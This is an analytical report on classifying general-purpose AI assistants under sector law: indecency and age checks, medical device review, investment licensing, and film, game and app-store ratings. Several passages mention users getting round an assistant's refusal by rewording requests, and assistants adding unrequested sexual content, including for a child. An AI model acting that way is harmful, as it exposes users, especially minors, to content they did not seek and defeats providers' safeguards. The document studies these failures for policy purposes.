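# Classifying general-purpose AI products whose outputs fall into many regulated categories

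## How one AI product comes to fall under many sets of rules

A general-purpose assistant is an AI product, offered to the public, that answers open-ended requests on almost any subject. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An assistant's provider is the company that offers it and controls its training, settings and filters. One assistant can produce material relevant to the rules on pornography, medical devices and investment advice. Each set of rules is older than these products and has its own regulator and its own definition of what it covers.

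Before a regulator can enforce a duty, someone has to do the classification, which means deciding what kind of thing the duty applies to and whether a particular thing is of that kind. This is usually easy for a cinema film or a blood-pressure monitor, but it is hard for an AI assistant, partly because it is unclear whether to classify a single answer, a feature, the whole product, or the company behind it.

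### One evening, three bodies of law

In one evening, a user might make three requests to an AI assistant in the same window, all answered by the same system. She asks for a sexually explicit story about two adults. Later she remembers that she missed her blood-pressure pill that morning and asks whether to take two that night. Before bed, she asks whether to move her pension into a fund she names.

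The story raises questions under the law on sexual material. Adults in the United States may lawfully read most such writing, so the legal duties mainly concern children. Many states require a commercial website to check its visitors' ages if it carries enough "material harmful to minors", meaning sexual material that adults may lawfully see but states may keep from children. Any method of checking or estimating a user's age is called age assurance. If one of these statutes applied to the assistant, the provider would have to establish the user's age before showing her the story, perhaps from an identity document or a face scan.

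Her question about the pill touches on medical device law. In the United States and the European Union, the term "device" includes software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker of a device that carries real risk must submit evidence of safety and performance before selling it, a step known as premarket review. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts this review. A pharmacist who answered the same question would be subject to professional licensing rules instead.

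The pension question may fall under financial regulation. In Britain, a firm whose business includes advising people on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority, and can commit a crime by giving such advice without it. American law requires many people and firms that are paid for advice on securities to register as investment advisers. The regulatory perimeter is the line between activities that need a regulator's permission and those that do not. Answering "What is a pension fund?" falls outside the perimeter, but answering "Should I move my pension into this one?" comes much closer to it and may fall inside.

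An age check concerns the user, premarket review concerns a product before anyone has used it, and authorisation concerns a firm's managers, finances and conduct over years. Whether a provider owes any of these three duties for what an assistant writes is a separate and harder question, and the answer depends on how each regulated category works.

### Trigger and consequence

A regulated category is a kind of content, product or activity to which the law attaches special duties. Each category has a trigger, which is the set of facts that brings something into it, and a consequence, which is who must do what and the penalty for failing to do it. For medical devices, the trigger is mainly the purpose for which the maker offers the product. For investment advice, it is a type of conduct that someone carries on as a business. For sexual material, it is the content itself and, under many statutes,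 how much of it a site carries.

When a product falls into a regulated category, the category's rules mostly apply together. A regulator cannot easily apply part of premarket review to a product that is only partly a medical device. Some regimes vary their requirements by tier, as device law does with risk classes, but the tiers apply only to products already in the category. Much therefore depends on the initial yes-or-no decision about whether a product belongs there.

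Legislators could accept that because most products did one main thing. Every audience of a film saw the same scenes, and a blood-pressure monitor measured blood pressure. The maker chose a product's purpose before selling it, and the physical design mostly kept that purpose from changing. The type of product was therefore a reasonable guide to the type of risk, and a reviewer could examine the product once.

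Bookshops, telephone lines and, later, search engines also carried every kind of content, but someone else had written the book, made the call or built the page, and the law could be applied to that person. An AI assistant composes its answer on request, and the provider does not read it before the user does.

In premarket review, the FDA has traditionally evaluated devices disease by disease. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a report on usage figures and the company's policy proposals, objects that this practice could lead the agency to demand performance data on every potential disease for a consumer AI device. OpenAI has an obvious interest in lighter review, but its description of the mismatch is fair. Disease-by-disease evaluation works for a single-purpose monitor but has no natural stopping point when users can ask about any illness.

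### Four things a rule can classify

The unit of classification is the thing that a rule sorts into a category. For AI assistants there are four candidates.

- An output is a single answer. The explicit story could count as sexual material while the reply about the pill, a few minutes later in the same chat, does not.
- A function is a separate feature or use of a product. In May 2026 OpenAI announced, in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), a feature that lets users connect their financial accounts and ask about their own spending and investments. A rule could give that feature a legal status of its own and leave the rest of ChatGPT alone.
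- A product is the whole thing on offer to the public. If a regulator declared ChatGPT to be a medical device, that status would govern everything ChatGPT does, the story included.
- A company is the legal person behind the product. A British investment firm's authorisation belongs to the firm, whether its staff advise by telephone, by letter or through an app.

The number of items to classify from the evening depends on the unit chosen. If the unit is the output, there are three items, which may belong to three categories. If it is the product, there is one item, and its status does not depend on the order or content of the requests. If it is the function, the result depends on where the features begin and end, which is not always visible. OpenAI, for example, lets users open the finance feature from a sidebar or by typing "@Finances" in the middle of any conversation.

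Existing law often uses different units within the same rule. An American age-check statute may cover a whole website based on a count of individual items of content. British financial law defines an activity and then places the duty on a firm.

### How often people make such requests

Requests about health are common whether counted by messages or by users. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide concern healthcare, that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users sends such a message each week, and that more than 40 million people do so every day. The company took these figures from its own anonymised message data. It defined healthcare broadly, including between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, such as comparing plans or handling a claim, which have little to do with medical device law.

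*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026), a study by outside researchers, found that health made up 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations in Pakistan, 6.7% in Nigeria, 7.1% in India and 11.6% in Brazil. The breakdown of these health conversations matters more for classification than the totals do. General health information was the largest group in every country. Questions about symptoms or about a condition and its care made up roughly a third of health conversations, and between 46% and 64% of health conversations concerned the user's own health. Some users probably phrase a personal worry as a general question, so the true personal share may be higher.

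Surveys count people instead of messages. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026. Thirty-four percent said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. *Poll* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, found that 32% had turned to chatbots for health information in the past year.

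OpenAI's own survey found a far higher share, with three in five American adults using AI tools for their health within three months. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that 49% of adults had used a chatbot at all, reported for ABC News in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). "AI tools" may be a broader term than "chatbots". About a third of adults is the safer estimate.

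The evidence on money is patchier. OpenAI wrote in its finance announcement that more than 200 million people a month come to ChatGPT for budgeting, investment questions, financial planning and similar help, but it did not explain there how it counted them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, put "Finance/Earning" at 17.7% in India, 11.6% in Brazil and 3.3% in Nigeria. The name suggests that the category includes making money as well as investing it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people's use of the assistant changes over time, classified 10.1% of conversations as health and 9.4% as finance. The study also examined the opening request in 50 random conversations per topic, and the finance requests included tax calculations, managing credit and investment decisions. Of these, only the requests about investment decisions come close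 to the pension question.

A topic count is therefore a poor measure of how often people ask for the kind of personal recommendation that licensing rules tend to cover. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier then picked out those in which someone asked what they personally should do, excluding requests for facts or general opinions.

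About 6% of the conversations qualified. Of those, 27% concerned health and wellness and 11% personal finance, or roughly 1.6% and 0.65% of all the conversations. Anthropic listed medication dosage among the high-stakes questions, so the pill in the running example reflects something people do ask about. Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public and the classifier makes mistakes, but these two problems together are too small to explain the gap between the share of conversations about health and the share that ask what to do about one's own health.

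Sexual content is the hardest of the three to measure. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started from about 4.5 million conversations and found romantic or sexual roleplay in fewer than 0.1% of them. Anthropic removed story-writing and other content creation before it counted, which would have excluded the explicit story in the running example, and it counted only roleplays with at least four messages from the user. Anthropic also forbids sexually explicit content on Claude and trains the model to discourage it, so a provider that permitted explicit writing could see a very different rate. *Bowling with ChatGPT* put roleplay at 6.4%, but people also roleplay things like job interviews and fantasy adventures, so that share does not measure sexual use.

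### Sector law as the default

Governments have so far relied heavily on existing regulators and laws. The most detailed evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the European Union. It records each provision directed at general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions with monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. The study excludes the United States and China because the most advanced developers are based there.

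Of the 101 documents found, 25 govern a single sector, such as finance, health or elections, and these contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Financial services has the most of these provisions, with 21. Health has eight, all from Singapore. In Britain, all twelve binding provisions are in two statutes, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of the twelve places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

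Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Nearly four in five existed before they took on AI, and nine are dedicated AI regulators. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and half of the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

A quarter is probably a low estimate of how much sector law matters. The study left out laws that apply to an assistant but are not aimed at general-purpose AI, such as ordinary medical device law and investment law. All three requests in the running example could fall under rules that the study did not count.

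The European Union has gone furthest in the other direction. Its AI Act of 2024 defines general-purpose AI models as a class, partly by their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and puts duties on the companies that build them. Some writers think the class is too broad to be a good target for rules. South Korea also bases duties on a property of the model, the amount of computing used to train it. Schwab and colleagues found that duties elsewhere depend on an actor's role or on the setting in which someone uses the system.

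Finance shows how regulation by sector can work without a statute. All five of the financial documents in the study are guidance or recommendations, yet a regulator with enforcement powers backs 15 of their 21 provisions. This is because four of the documents come from authorities that already supervise the firms they address. A licensed firm that ignores one of these documents can expect the authority to raise it at the next inspection.

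A financial supervisor has authority only over the institutions it licenses. Duties borrowed from older rules still apply only to the events those rules cover, so an AI failure that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may trigger no duty at all. If the user asks her bank's chatbot about her pension, the supervisor's guidance on AI applies to the bank. If she asks a general-purpose assistant whose provider holds no financial licence, that guidance does not cover the provider. Whether financial rules apply to the provider then depends on whether answering her question is itself an activity that needs a licence.

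## Broadcast indecency and classification by medium

Financial supervisors have authority over the firms they license, whatever channel those firms use to reach customers. American indecency law instead depends on the channel. The same words can be lawful on a record or a website but punishable on the radio at two in the afternoon. Under a similar rule for AI assistants, a regulator could decide once what kind of channel an assistant is and apply that decision to everything it writes.

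### What counts as indecent on the air

Since 1927, US federal law has forbidden "obscene, indecent, or profane language" on the radio. Obscene material is sexual material so offensive and so lacking in value that the Constitution does not protect it. Indecent material is milder, and adults have a right to it, so the government can restrict it only in some settings.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, defined indecency in 1975. Under its definition, language is indecent if it describes sexual or excretory activities or organs, does so in a way that is patently offensive by community standards for broadcasting, and is broadcast when children may well be listening. The second condition also depends on the medium, and the third depends on the time of broadcast.

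The definition grew out of a single complaint. On 30 October 1973 a New York station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played a 12-minute monologue in which the comedian George Carlin discussed, and repeatedly used, the words nobody could say on the air. The station had warned its listeners beforehand. A man who heard the monologue while driving with his young son wrote to the FCC that he could perhaps understand selling the record for private use, but not broadcasting it. The FCC ruled the broadcast indecent but imposed no penalty, and kept the ruling with the station's licence file in case of further complaints.

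In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978) the Supreme Court upheld that ruling by five votes to four, on two grounds. The first was that broadcasting is uniquely pervasive. It reaches people at home, where their right to be left alone outweighs the speaker's rights, and because listeners tune in and out, a warning at the start misses many of them. Justice Stevens compared turning off the radio after hearing the words to running away after the first blow of an assault. The second ground was that broadcasting is uniquely accessible to children, including those too young to read. Justice Powell pointed out in a separate opinion that a broadcaster, unlike a bookshop that can turn children away, cannot reach willing adults without also reaching children.

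Both grounds have critics. Justice Brennan, in dissent (reprinted in the University of Virginia's *Case*), thought the listener's discomfort was minimal because anyone could change the station. Samaha (2010), in *The Story of FCC v. Pacifica Foundation*, wrote that the decision probably seems ridiculous to most people who teach it, and called the evidence behind the FCC's child-protection mission questionable. The Court has not overruled the decision, but the majority kept it narrow. They did not decide whether it would apply to a two-way radio conversation between a cab driver and a dispatcher, or whether a station could play the monologue late in the evening.

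### The safe harbour and the watershed

The FCC described its aim as "channeling", which meant moving indecent material to hours when few children would hear it. The late hours when stations may broadcast it are known as the safe harbour. The FCC later tried to ban indecent broadcasts 24 hours a day. In a report defending the ban, the FCC (1990) allowed accused stations one defence, which was to show that no children were in fact in the audience in their market at the time. A federal appeals court rejected the ban the following year. The restriction now runs from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., according to Midpage's case summary, *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*.

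Britain has a similar rule for television, the watershed. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, generally bars material unsuitable for children between 5.30 a.m. and 9 p.m. The rule covers violence and other unsuitable material as well as sex and swearing. But Ofcom lets some pay services show stronger films during the day if viewers must enter a PIN.

### Scarcity and the licence

An older argument for regulating broadcasters rests on the shortage of frequencies. The FCC once required stations to offer reply time to people they had attacked on air, and broadcasters objected that no one could impose such a duty on a newspaper. The Supreme Court rejected this objection in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). It reasoned that if 100 people want to broadcast and there are 10 frequencies, the government has to turn most of them away, so nobody can have the same right to broadcast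 that everyone has to speak or publish. Under the ruling, broadcasters hold their licences partly on behalf of the community, and the rights of viewers and listeners come before theirs.

The broadcasters also argued that better technology had ended the shortage. The justices disagreed because police, ambulance and other services were using more of the spectrum, and the main television band was almost full in the largest markets.

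Scarcity was one of four reasons the FCC gave for its ruling on the Carlin monologue, and the Court in *Pacifica* did not rely on it. It still matters because it explains why stations needed licences, and licences gave the regulator power over whatever a station broadcast, including medical advice. In 1931 a federal appeals court upheld the radio regulator's refusal to renew the licence of a station controlled by a doctor, who answered listeners' medical questions on air and often prescribed mixtures that his own pharmaceutical association prepared.

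### Where the reasoning stopped

In the 1980s companies began selling recorded sexual messages by telephone. Congress banned all indecent commercial messages of this kind in 1988, for adults as well as children, and the government defended the ban by citing *Pacifica*. In *Sable Communications of California, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), every Supreme Court justice agreed that the ban on indecent messages was unconstitutional. The Court reasoned that callers are not a captive audience because they have to take "affirmative steps" to hear the message. *Pacifica* had also concerned the hour of a broadcast, not a total ban.

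The justices gave weight to a less drastic option, the rules the FCC had settled on before the ban, which protected a company from prosecution if it took payment by credit card, required an access code or scrambled the message. A federal prosecutor had told Congress that these methods would almost eliminate calls from minors, though they were not foolproof. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but observed that deciding how many children getting through is too many is a value judgment. Congress then passed a narrower law and the FCC wrote new rules, which a federal appeals court upheld.

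The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send or display indecent material online to people under 18. The Supreme Court struck down those provisions in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). It found that the internet lacked the three features that had justified special rules for broadcasting: a long history of regulation, scarce frequencies and invasiveness. The Court relied on the trial court's finding that users seldom come across content by accident.

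Cable television was a harder case because sexual programming sometimes reached households that had not paid for it. Cable companies scrambled these channels, but imperfectly, and some pictures or sound came through. Congress required the companies to block such channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most restricted the hours, although 30% to 50% of adult programming was watched before 10 p.m. The Supreme Court struck the rule down by a majority of five in *United States et al. v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc* (2000). A cable company, unlike a radio station, can block a channel in a single home, and another section of the same law already required companies to do so free of charge for any subscriber who asked.

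Fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked for blocking, and the government took this as proof that blocking on request did not work. The majority thought that few subscribers might have known of the option, or that few might have had the problem. The government had the burden of showing which explanation was true, and it had not done so. This is a demanding standard for anyone who wants to replace an optional control with a general restriction.

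The last of these cases concerned how clear the rule was. Under FCC guidelines from 2001, a key question was whether a broadcast dwelt on the offensive material or repeated it at length. The FCC later declared that a single expletive could be enough, and applied the new standard to earlier broadcasts. According to Justia's *Fed. Commc'n Comm'n v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2012), these were live programmes on Fox that included two isolated utterances of obscene words in total, and an ABC show with about seven seconds of nudity. The Supreme Court ruled against the FCC because the broadcasters had not had fair notice. It did not decide whether the indecency policy violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, as MTSU's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations (2012)* explains. A regulator that first announced in a case against an AI provider that "indecent"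 covers a chatbot's replies would probably face the same objection about notice.

### Whether an assistant intrudes

On its face, an assistant is much closer to the telephone service in *Sable* than to a radio broadcast. The woman in the running example typed a request for an explicit story and received one. She was not a captive audience, and nobody else received the story.

The widespread use of assistants does not seem enough to bring them under *Pacifica*, even though the Court there described broadcasting as "pervasive." Brotman and Hawkins (2019) accepted that the internet had become pervasive in American life but argued that *Reno* still applied in full. This seems right, because the Court's concern in 1978 was with unwanted material arriving in the home, and a medium can have a billion users without delivering such material. An assistant preinstalled on a phone is present all day,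 but it mostly produces output only when its owner asks for something. The comparison with the internet weakens if providers let assistants start conversations. OpenAI moved in that direction in 2025 with Pulse, which prepares a daily update without being asked each time, although the user chooses to turn it on.

The larger difficulty is that people can ask an assistant about anything, and the reply may go beyond what they asked for. People who dialled a sex line knew what they would hear. Suppose a 13-year-old boy asks for help with a short story about a school trip and the assistant adds a sex scene. He took affirmative steps to reach the assistant but none to reach that scene. Closing the app afterwards is much like turning off the radio after hearing the words. Users of companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, have complained of uninvited sexual advances.

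Some content is hard to classify as either requested or unexpected. For example, a long roleplay may gradually become more sexual, with the user going along with each step but never asking for the next.

Rules that depend on the medium are hard to apply to an AI assistant. A radio station had the same relationship with all its listeners, so a court could describe that relationship once. An assistant can give one user exactly what she asked for and show another content he didn't ask for. The distinction between requested and intrusive content still makes sense, but a regulator would have to apply it to each exchange.

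### Children and shared speakers

Accessibility to children is the stronger of the two arguments in *Pacifica*. The trial court in *Reno* found that a child needed some ability to read to use the internet unattended, but a voice assistant doesn't require reading. A four-year-old can talk to a smart speaker and can also hear its answers to other people's questions.

Justice Powell's point about broadcasting does not apply here, though, because a provider sends each reply separately. It can refuse an explicit story on one account and write it on another, which is a finer control than the household blocking in *Playboy*. It can also place a warning directly before the reply, so no one misses it by tuning in late. Shared speakers are an exception because the provider may not know who is speaking or who else is in the room. A stricter rule for shared speakers would be easier to defend than one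 for the whole assistant.

The arguments from scarcity and licensing apply least well to AI products. Few companies can afford to train the strongest models, and computing capacity is limited, but one company's chatbot does not interfere with another's the way two stations on the same frequency do. Governments also did not have to choose a few providers from many applicants, so they cannot claim that a provider holds its place on the public's behalf.

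### A safe harbour for a service with no schedule

A literal safe harbour would let an assistant write explicit stories only at night. The FCC's first rules for explicit telephone messages took this approach, protecting companies that operated only between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. Eastern time, but a federal appeals court set that part aside in 1984. The restriction kept adults from the messages during the day and did not stop children from calling at night. With an assistant, it would likewise make the woman in the running example wait until evening for her story and let a 13-year-old get one at 11 p.m.

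The safe harbour used time of day as a rough estimate of who was listening. The exception the FCC offered in 1990, for stations that could show no children were in the audience, depended on the audience itself. An AI provider deals with one account at a time and can ask about its user directly, so the equivalent of the safe harbour would be a condition on the user.

Under the FCC's telephone rules, a company using access codes reviewed a caller's written application, satisfied itself that the caller was at least 18, and sent a code by post. The AI equivalent might be an adult setting that stays off until the provider has established the user's age. American courts may now be more open to such a requirement than *Sable* and *Playboy* suggest. According to a headline on the free-speech group FIRE's page *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group*, the Supreme Court has upheld age verification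 for adult websites under a less demanding test.

An adult setting would create a privacy risk that the telephone codes did not. Someone who proved her age to a sex line gave her name to a company that sold nothing else, but the woman in the running example would be identifying herself to a company that also has her questions about blood pressure and her pension. A provider could reduce the risk by having another company check her age and report only whether she is an adult.

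An age check does not protect adults who don't want explicit material. To protect them, the rule would also have to require that the assistant write such material only after a user asks for it. Broadcasting law has no such requirement. An adult who hears something indecent on the radio at eleven at night has no complaint under the FCC's rules, because the safe harbour protects children and leaves adults to change the station.

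## Film and game ratings and classification of a finished work

A film rating belongs to one particular work, so an R-rated film is R-rated in every cinema at any time of day, whereas broadcasting rules depend on the channel and the hour. If regulators treated an AI assistant like a film, a reviewer would examine it before release and give it an age label, which parents could use to decide whether a child should have it.

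### How a film gets its label

The American film industry set up its present rating system in 1968, according to the Motion Picture Association's *Informing Parents Since 1968*. An independent group of parents who work for the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) decides the ratings. CARA's *Classification and Rating Rules* describe the system as voluntary. The raters watch the whole finished film, discuss it and vote. A studio that dislikes the result can edit the film and resubmit it, appeal, or release it unrated, although many cinemas will not show unrated films.

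The panel rates about 700 films a year, according to NBC Los Angeles. Its rules let a PG-13 film use the F-word once as an expletive, and a second use moves the film to R. The raters judge a film as a whole, weighing each scene in context, but a single line can still decide the rating. They can work this way because a film has a fixed number of lines.

The industry adopted ratings after the courts had weakened government censorship. In *Mutual Film Corp. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the Supreme Court held that showing films was a business and not part of the press, which let states require a censor's approval before a screening. The Court abandoned that position in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), when it ruled that New York could not withdraw a film's licence for being "sacrilegious". In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court allowed advance review only if the censor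 went to court promptly, had the burden of proving that the film lacked constitutional protection, and delayed the film only briefly in the meantime.

An American agency that wanted to approve an assistant's fiction in advance would probably face the same conditions. They would be hard to meet because the agency, unlike a film censor, would have no finished work to show the judge, since the assistant would not yet have written the stories.

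The games industry set up its own rating body, the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), in 1994. California later passed a law banning the sale of violent video games to anyone under 18. The Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), holding that the Constitution protects games as it protects books and films. The state had argued that games were different because the player takes part in the violence. Justice Scalia replied for the majority that books had let readers choose how a story goes since at least 1969. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, thought the Court had dismissed the difference too quickly. Fiction written by an AI assistant is even more interactive because the user can steer every sentence, but after *Brown* that alone would probably not justify a similar law.

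Britain gave some of its ratings legal force. The film industry founded what is now the British Board of Film Classification in 1912, and local councils, which license cinemas, usually follow its decisions. Under the Video Recordings Act 1984, it is generally a crime to sell a video that has no certificate, or to sell one to a buyer below the age on the certificate. Since 2012 a separate body has rated most games under the same Act. The Act covers moving images produced from stored data, so a written story falls outside it. A certificate does not cover altered or expanded versions of a work. Under that rule, an AI provider that replaced its model every few weeks could not keep a certificate for long.

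### Content that players unlocked

Nobody can watch a whole game the way CARA's raters watch a film, so the ESRB has publishers fill in a questionnaire about the type and frequency of violence, sex, gambling and similar content, and submit footage of the most extreme examples. The US Federal Trade Commission described this procedure in its complaint *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc. and Rockstar Games, Inc.* (2006).

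The complaint concerned Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas, which Take-Two and its subsidiary Rockstar submitted to the ESRB in September 2004. The ESRB rated it M, for players aged 17 and over. The companies had cut an unfinished sequence in which the player controls simulated sex, but had left its code on the disc. In June 2005 an outside programmer released a modification called Hot Coffee that switched the sequence on.

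In July, the ESRB revoked the game's rating and changed it to Adults Only. Some large retailers refuse to stock games with that rating. ESRB (2005) announced that Rockstar had to stop sales until shops put new stickers on their copies or exchanged them for a version without the scenes. Take-Two (2005) stopped making the old version and lowered its earnings forecast.

The ESRB's published rules had covered content that players could reach with cheat codes but had not mentioned content they could reach only by modifying the game. The FTC acknowledged this but still charged the companies with deception, because they had advertised the M rating without disclosing that the discs held material the ESRB had never rated. The settlement carried no fine, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Take-Two Says FTC Approves Settlement* (2006). The ESRB and the FTC both held the companies responsible, although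 an outsider had written the program that unlocked the material.

After San Andreas, the ESRB told publishers to disclose locked content or remove it. Less than a year later, it raised the rating of The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion from Teen to Mature. ESRB (2006) gave two reasons. The gore was more detailed than its raters had understood, and the PC version contained a locked art file that let players use an outside tool to make female characters topless. Engadget's *Bethesda responds to Oblivion rating change* (2006) reports that the publisher, Bethesda, accepted the new rating but insisted that its report had been complete and included a 60-page document on the game's explicit content. The gore is the stronger reason, since players could see it without modifying the game.

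In 2007, by contrast, the ESRB kept the M rating for Manhunt 2 after hackers removed a blur effect that obscured some of the killings. ESRB (2007) explained that the publisher had disclosed the scenes, that the hackers had altered the game rather than unlocking content already in it, and that players needed unauthorised software or hardware to see the result.

The ESRB's rule is clear enough for a game on a disc. The publisher is responsible for the finished content it ships, including locked content, but not for what outsiders make by altering material it has disclosed. Under that rule, an AI provider would have almost nothing to disclose, because the explicit story in the running example does not exist in finished form until the woman asks for it.

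Manhunt 2 is a closer comparison because its blur effect worked somewhat like the content filters that AI providers use. These filters automatically label a request or an answer as belonging to a category so that the provider can block it. But the ESRB excused the publisher partly because players had to get around their consoles' security to remove the blur. Someone who talks an assistant out of a refusal needs only the text box, so the unwanted content is easier to reach than the scenes in San Andreas were.

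### Online play and ratings by questionnaire

Online games raised a different problem, because other players add content while the game is running. The ESRB responded with a notice that it does not rate online interactions. Its rating covered what the publisher had made, so parents had to consider separately what strangers might say. Publishers must, however, submit add-on content for a new decision if it goes beyond the game's existing rating.

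The same notice on an assistant would cover nearly everything the product does, so the ESRB would have little left to rate. It would also be misleading, because the user is not talking to another person. The provider trained the model and chose its settings, so an assistant's answer looks more like the publisher's own content than like another player's chat.

App stores had far more apps than any panel could examine, so the International Age Rating Coalition, which several national rating bodies formed in 2013, uses a single questionnaire. A developer describes the app once, and software converts the answers into a rating for each region, such as the ESRB's Teen in the United States. Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games, and the ads served on both* describes this process for Google Play, and Google says developers and the coalition are responsible for the ratings. The rating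 bodies can check an app afterwards and correct its rating, but until then the rating is based on the developer's own answers.

### How the app stores rate assistants and companions

Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* lists the topics in Apple's own questionnaire. For most topics, the developer reports whether the content is absent, infrequent or frequent. Infrequent medical or treatment information gives an app a rating of at least 13+, and frequent information gives it 16+. Infrequent sexual content leads to 13+ and frequent to 18+. Apple does not publish apps with any graphic sexual content. 9to5Mac reported that in 2025 Apple reminded developers to count AI assistants and chatbot features when they estimate these frequencies.

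The two stores often disagree, as these ratings from 2026 show.

| App | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13+ (June) | Teen (January) |
| Claude | 18+ (June) | Teen (June) |
| Character.AI, a companion app | 18+ (May) | Teen (July) |
| Replika, a companion app | 17+ (July) | Teen (July) |

The App Store's *ChatGPT* listing describes its medical information as "infrequent", which is true as a share of messages but not as a count of people. According to OpenAI, about one message in twenty concerns healthcare, and over 40 million people a day send such messages. Apple's category is narrower, covering diagnosis and treatment. In the four-country study, roughly a third of health conversations concerned symptoms or a condition. If the same proportion of those 40 million people fall into Apple's category, it still includes over 13 million people a day. Apple's definitions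 set no threshold for either measure, and the choice between them decides whether ChatGPT is rated 13+ or 16+.

Claude is probably rated 18+ because Anthropic accepts only adult users, not because of its content. Its App Store listing describes sexual content, medical information and the other sensitive topics as infrequent, which by Apple's table would make it 13+. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the company uses age information from the app stores to keep out people under 18. A parent comparing ChatGPT and Claude on an iPhone could easily conclude that Claude's answers are more explicit.

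Companion apps have looser ratings than the assistants do. Deepsee.io, a firm that checks the quality of advertising space, studied 4,346 of them in July 2026 and found that 60% had ratings open to minors, PPC Land reported. On Apple's store, 1,058 had the lowest rating, 4+, including one named ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend. Of the 306 apps on both stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ on Apple's, and only four had the stricter rating on Google Play. Deepsee.io classified the apps by their titles and store descriptions, so some may be milder than their names suggest. That is less likely to explain the differences between the stores, which involve the same apps.

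Apple tightened its rule in November 2026 and now requires developers to declare whether an app enables dating, either between people or with an AI companion (Moon, 2026, *Apple will start mandating age requirements for dating apps*). Apps that do are rated 18+. Apple's definition covers a persistent character or "conversational companion" that engages the user in sexual or romantic exchanges, however rarely these occur. An assistant with a memory and a steady personality might therefore meet the definition if it agreed to play someone's girlfriend, even if few people asked.

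Neither store's questionnaire covers most of what the woman in the running example did that evening. Apple has no category for financial advice, so her pension question doesn't affect the label. Her question about the blood-pressure pill counts, but only toward the age rating, even though a wrong answer would mainly endanger older people.

### A rating made by testing

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews films and games for parents, rates chatbots by using them. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, roughly half before OpenAI launched a teenage version of ChatGPT in August and half after. They mostly used accounts registered to teenagers and kept the default settings. The organisation rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

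The main failures concerned teenagers in distress, not sexual content. ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual roleplay prompt in the set. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a referral to some source of help. The share of replies to these prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after. A questionnaire about content could not have found this, because the problem was what the replies left out.

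Common Sense Media weighs each harm by severity and likelihood instead of averaging its scores, so a rare but grave failure can decide the rating. OpenAI's model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, and the testers did not try voice or image generation. The organisation's institute for this work takes money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, among others, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. The same article lists Common Sense Media's rating for Claude as "moderate risk", which reverses the order on Apple's store, where Claude has the stricter label. Both orders make sense, since Apple's label for Claude probably reflects who may use it, while Common Sense Media's rating reflects how it behaved.

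### One assistant, three labels

Testing shows that a generator can be rated, but the rating depends on which outputs the tester looks at. Suppose three teams use Apple's scale to rate an assistant that readily answers medical questions and refuses to write explicit sex scenes, but gives in if a user rewords the request often enough. The teams could reach different ratings if they looked at different outputs.

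One team randomly samples 10,000 real conversations and finds medical guidance in 200, mild sexual content in 30 and graphic content in none. Medical guidance and mild sexual content both look infrequent, so the label is 13+.

Another team tests the default settings by sending 500 prepared requests from a new account, 50 on each of ten sensitive topics. The assistant refuses the sexual requests and gives full guidance on all 50 medical ones. The team reports that medical information is frequent, because the assistant supplies it whenever anyone asks, and the label is 16+.

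The last team looks for the worst output the assistant can produce. After an afternoon of rewording prompts, the team gets one explicit scene. Apple's rule on graphic sexual content has no exception for rare cases, so the assistant cannot be in the App Store.

None of the teams has made a mistake. The three methods would give nearly the same answer for a film, because the sample, the ordinary version and the worst scene all come from the same two hours of footage.

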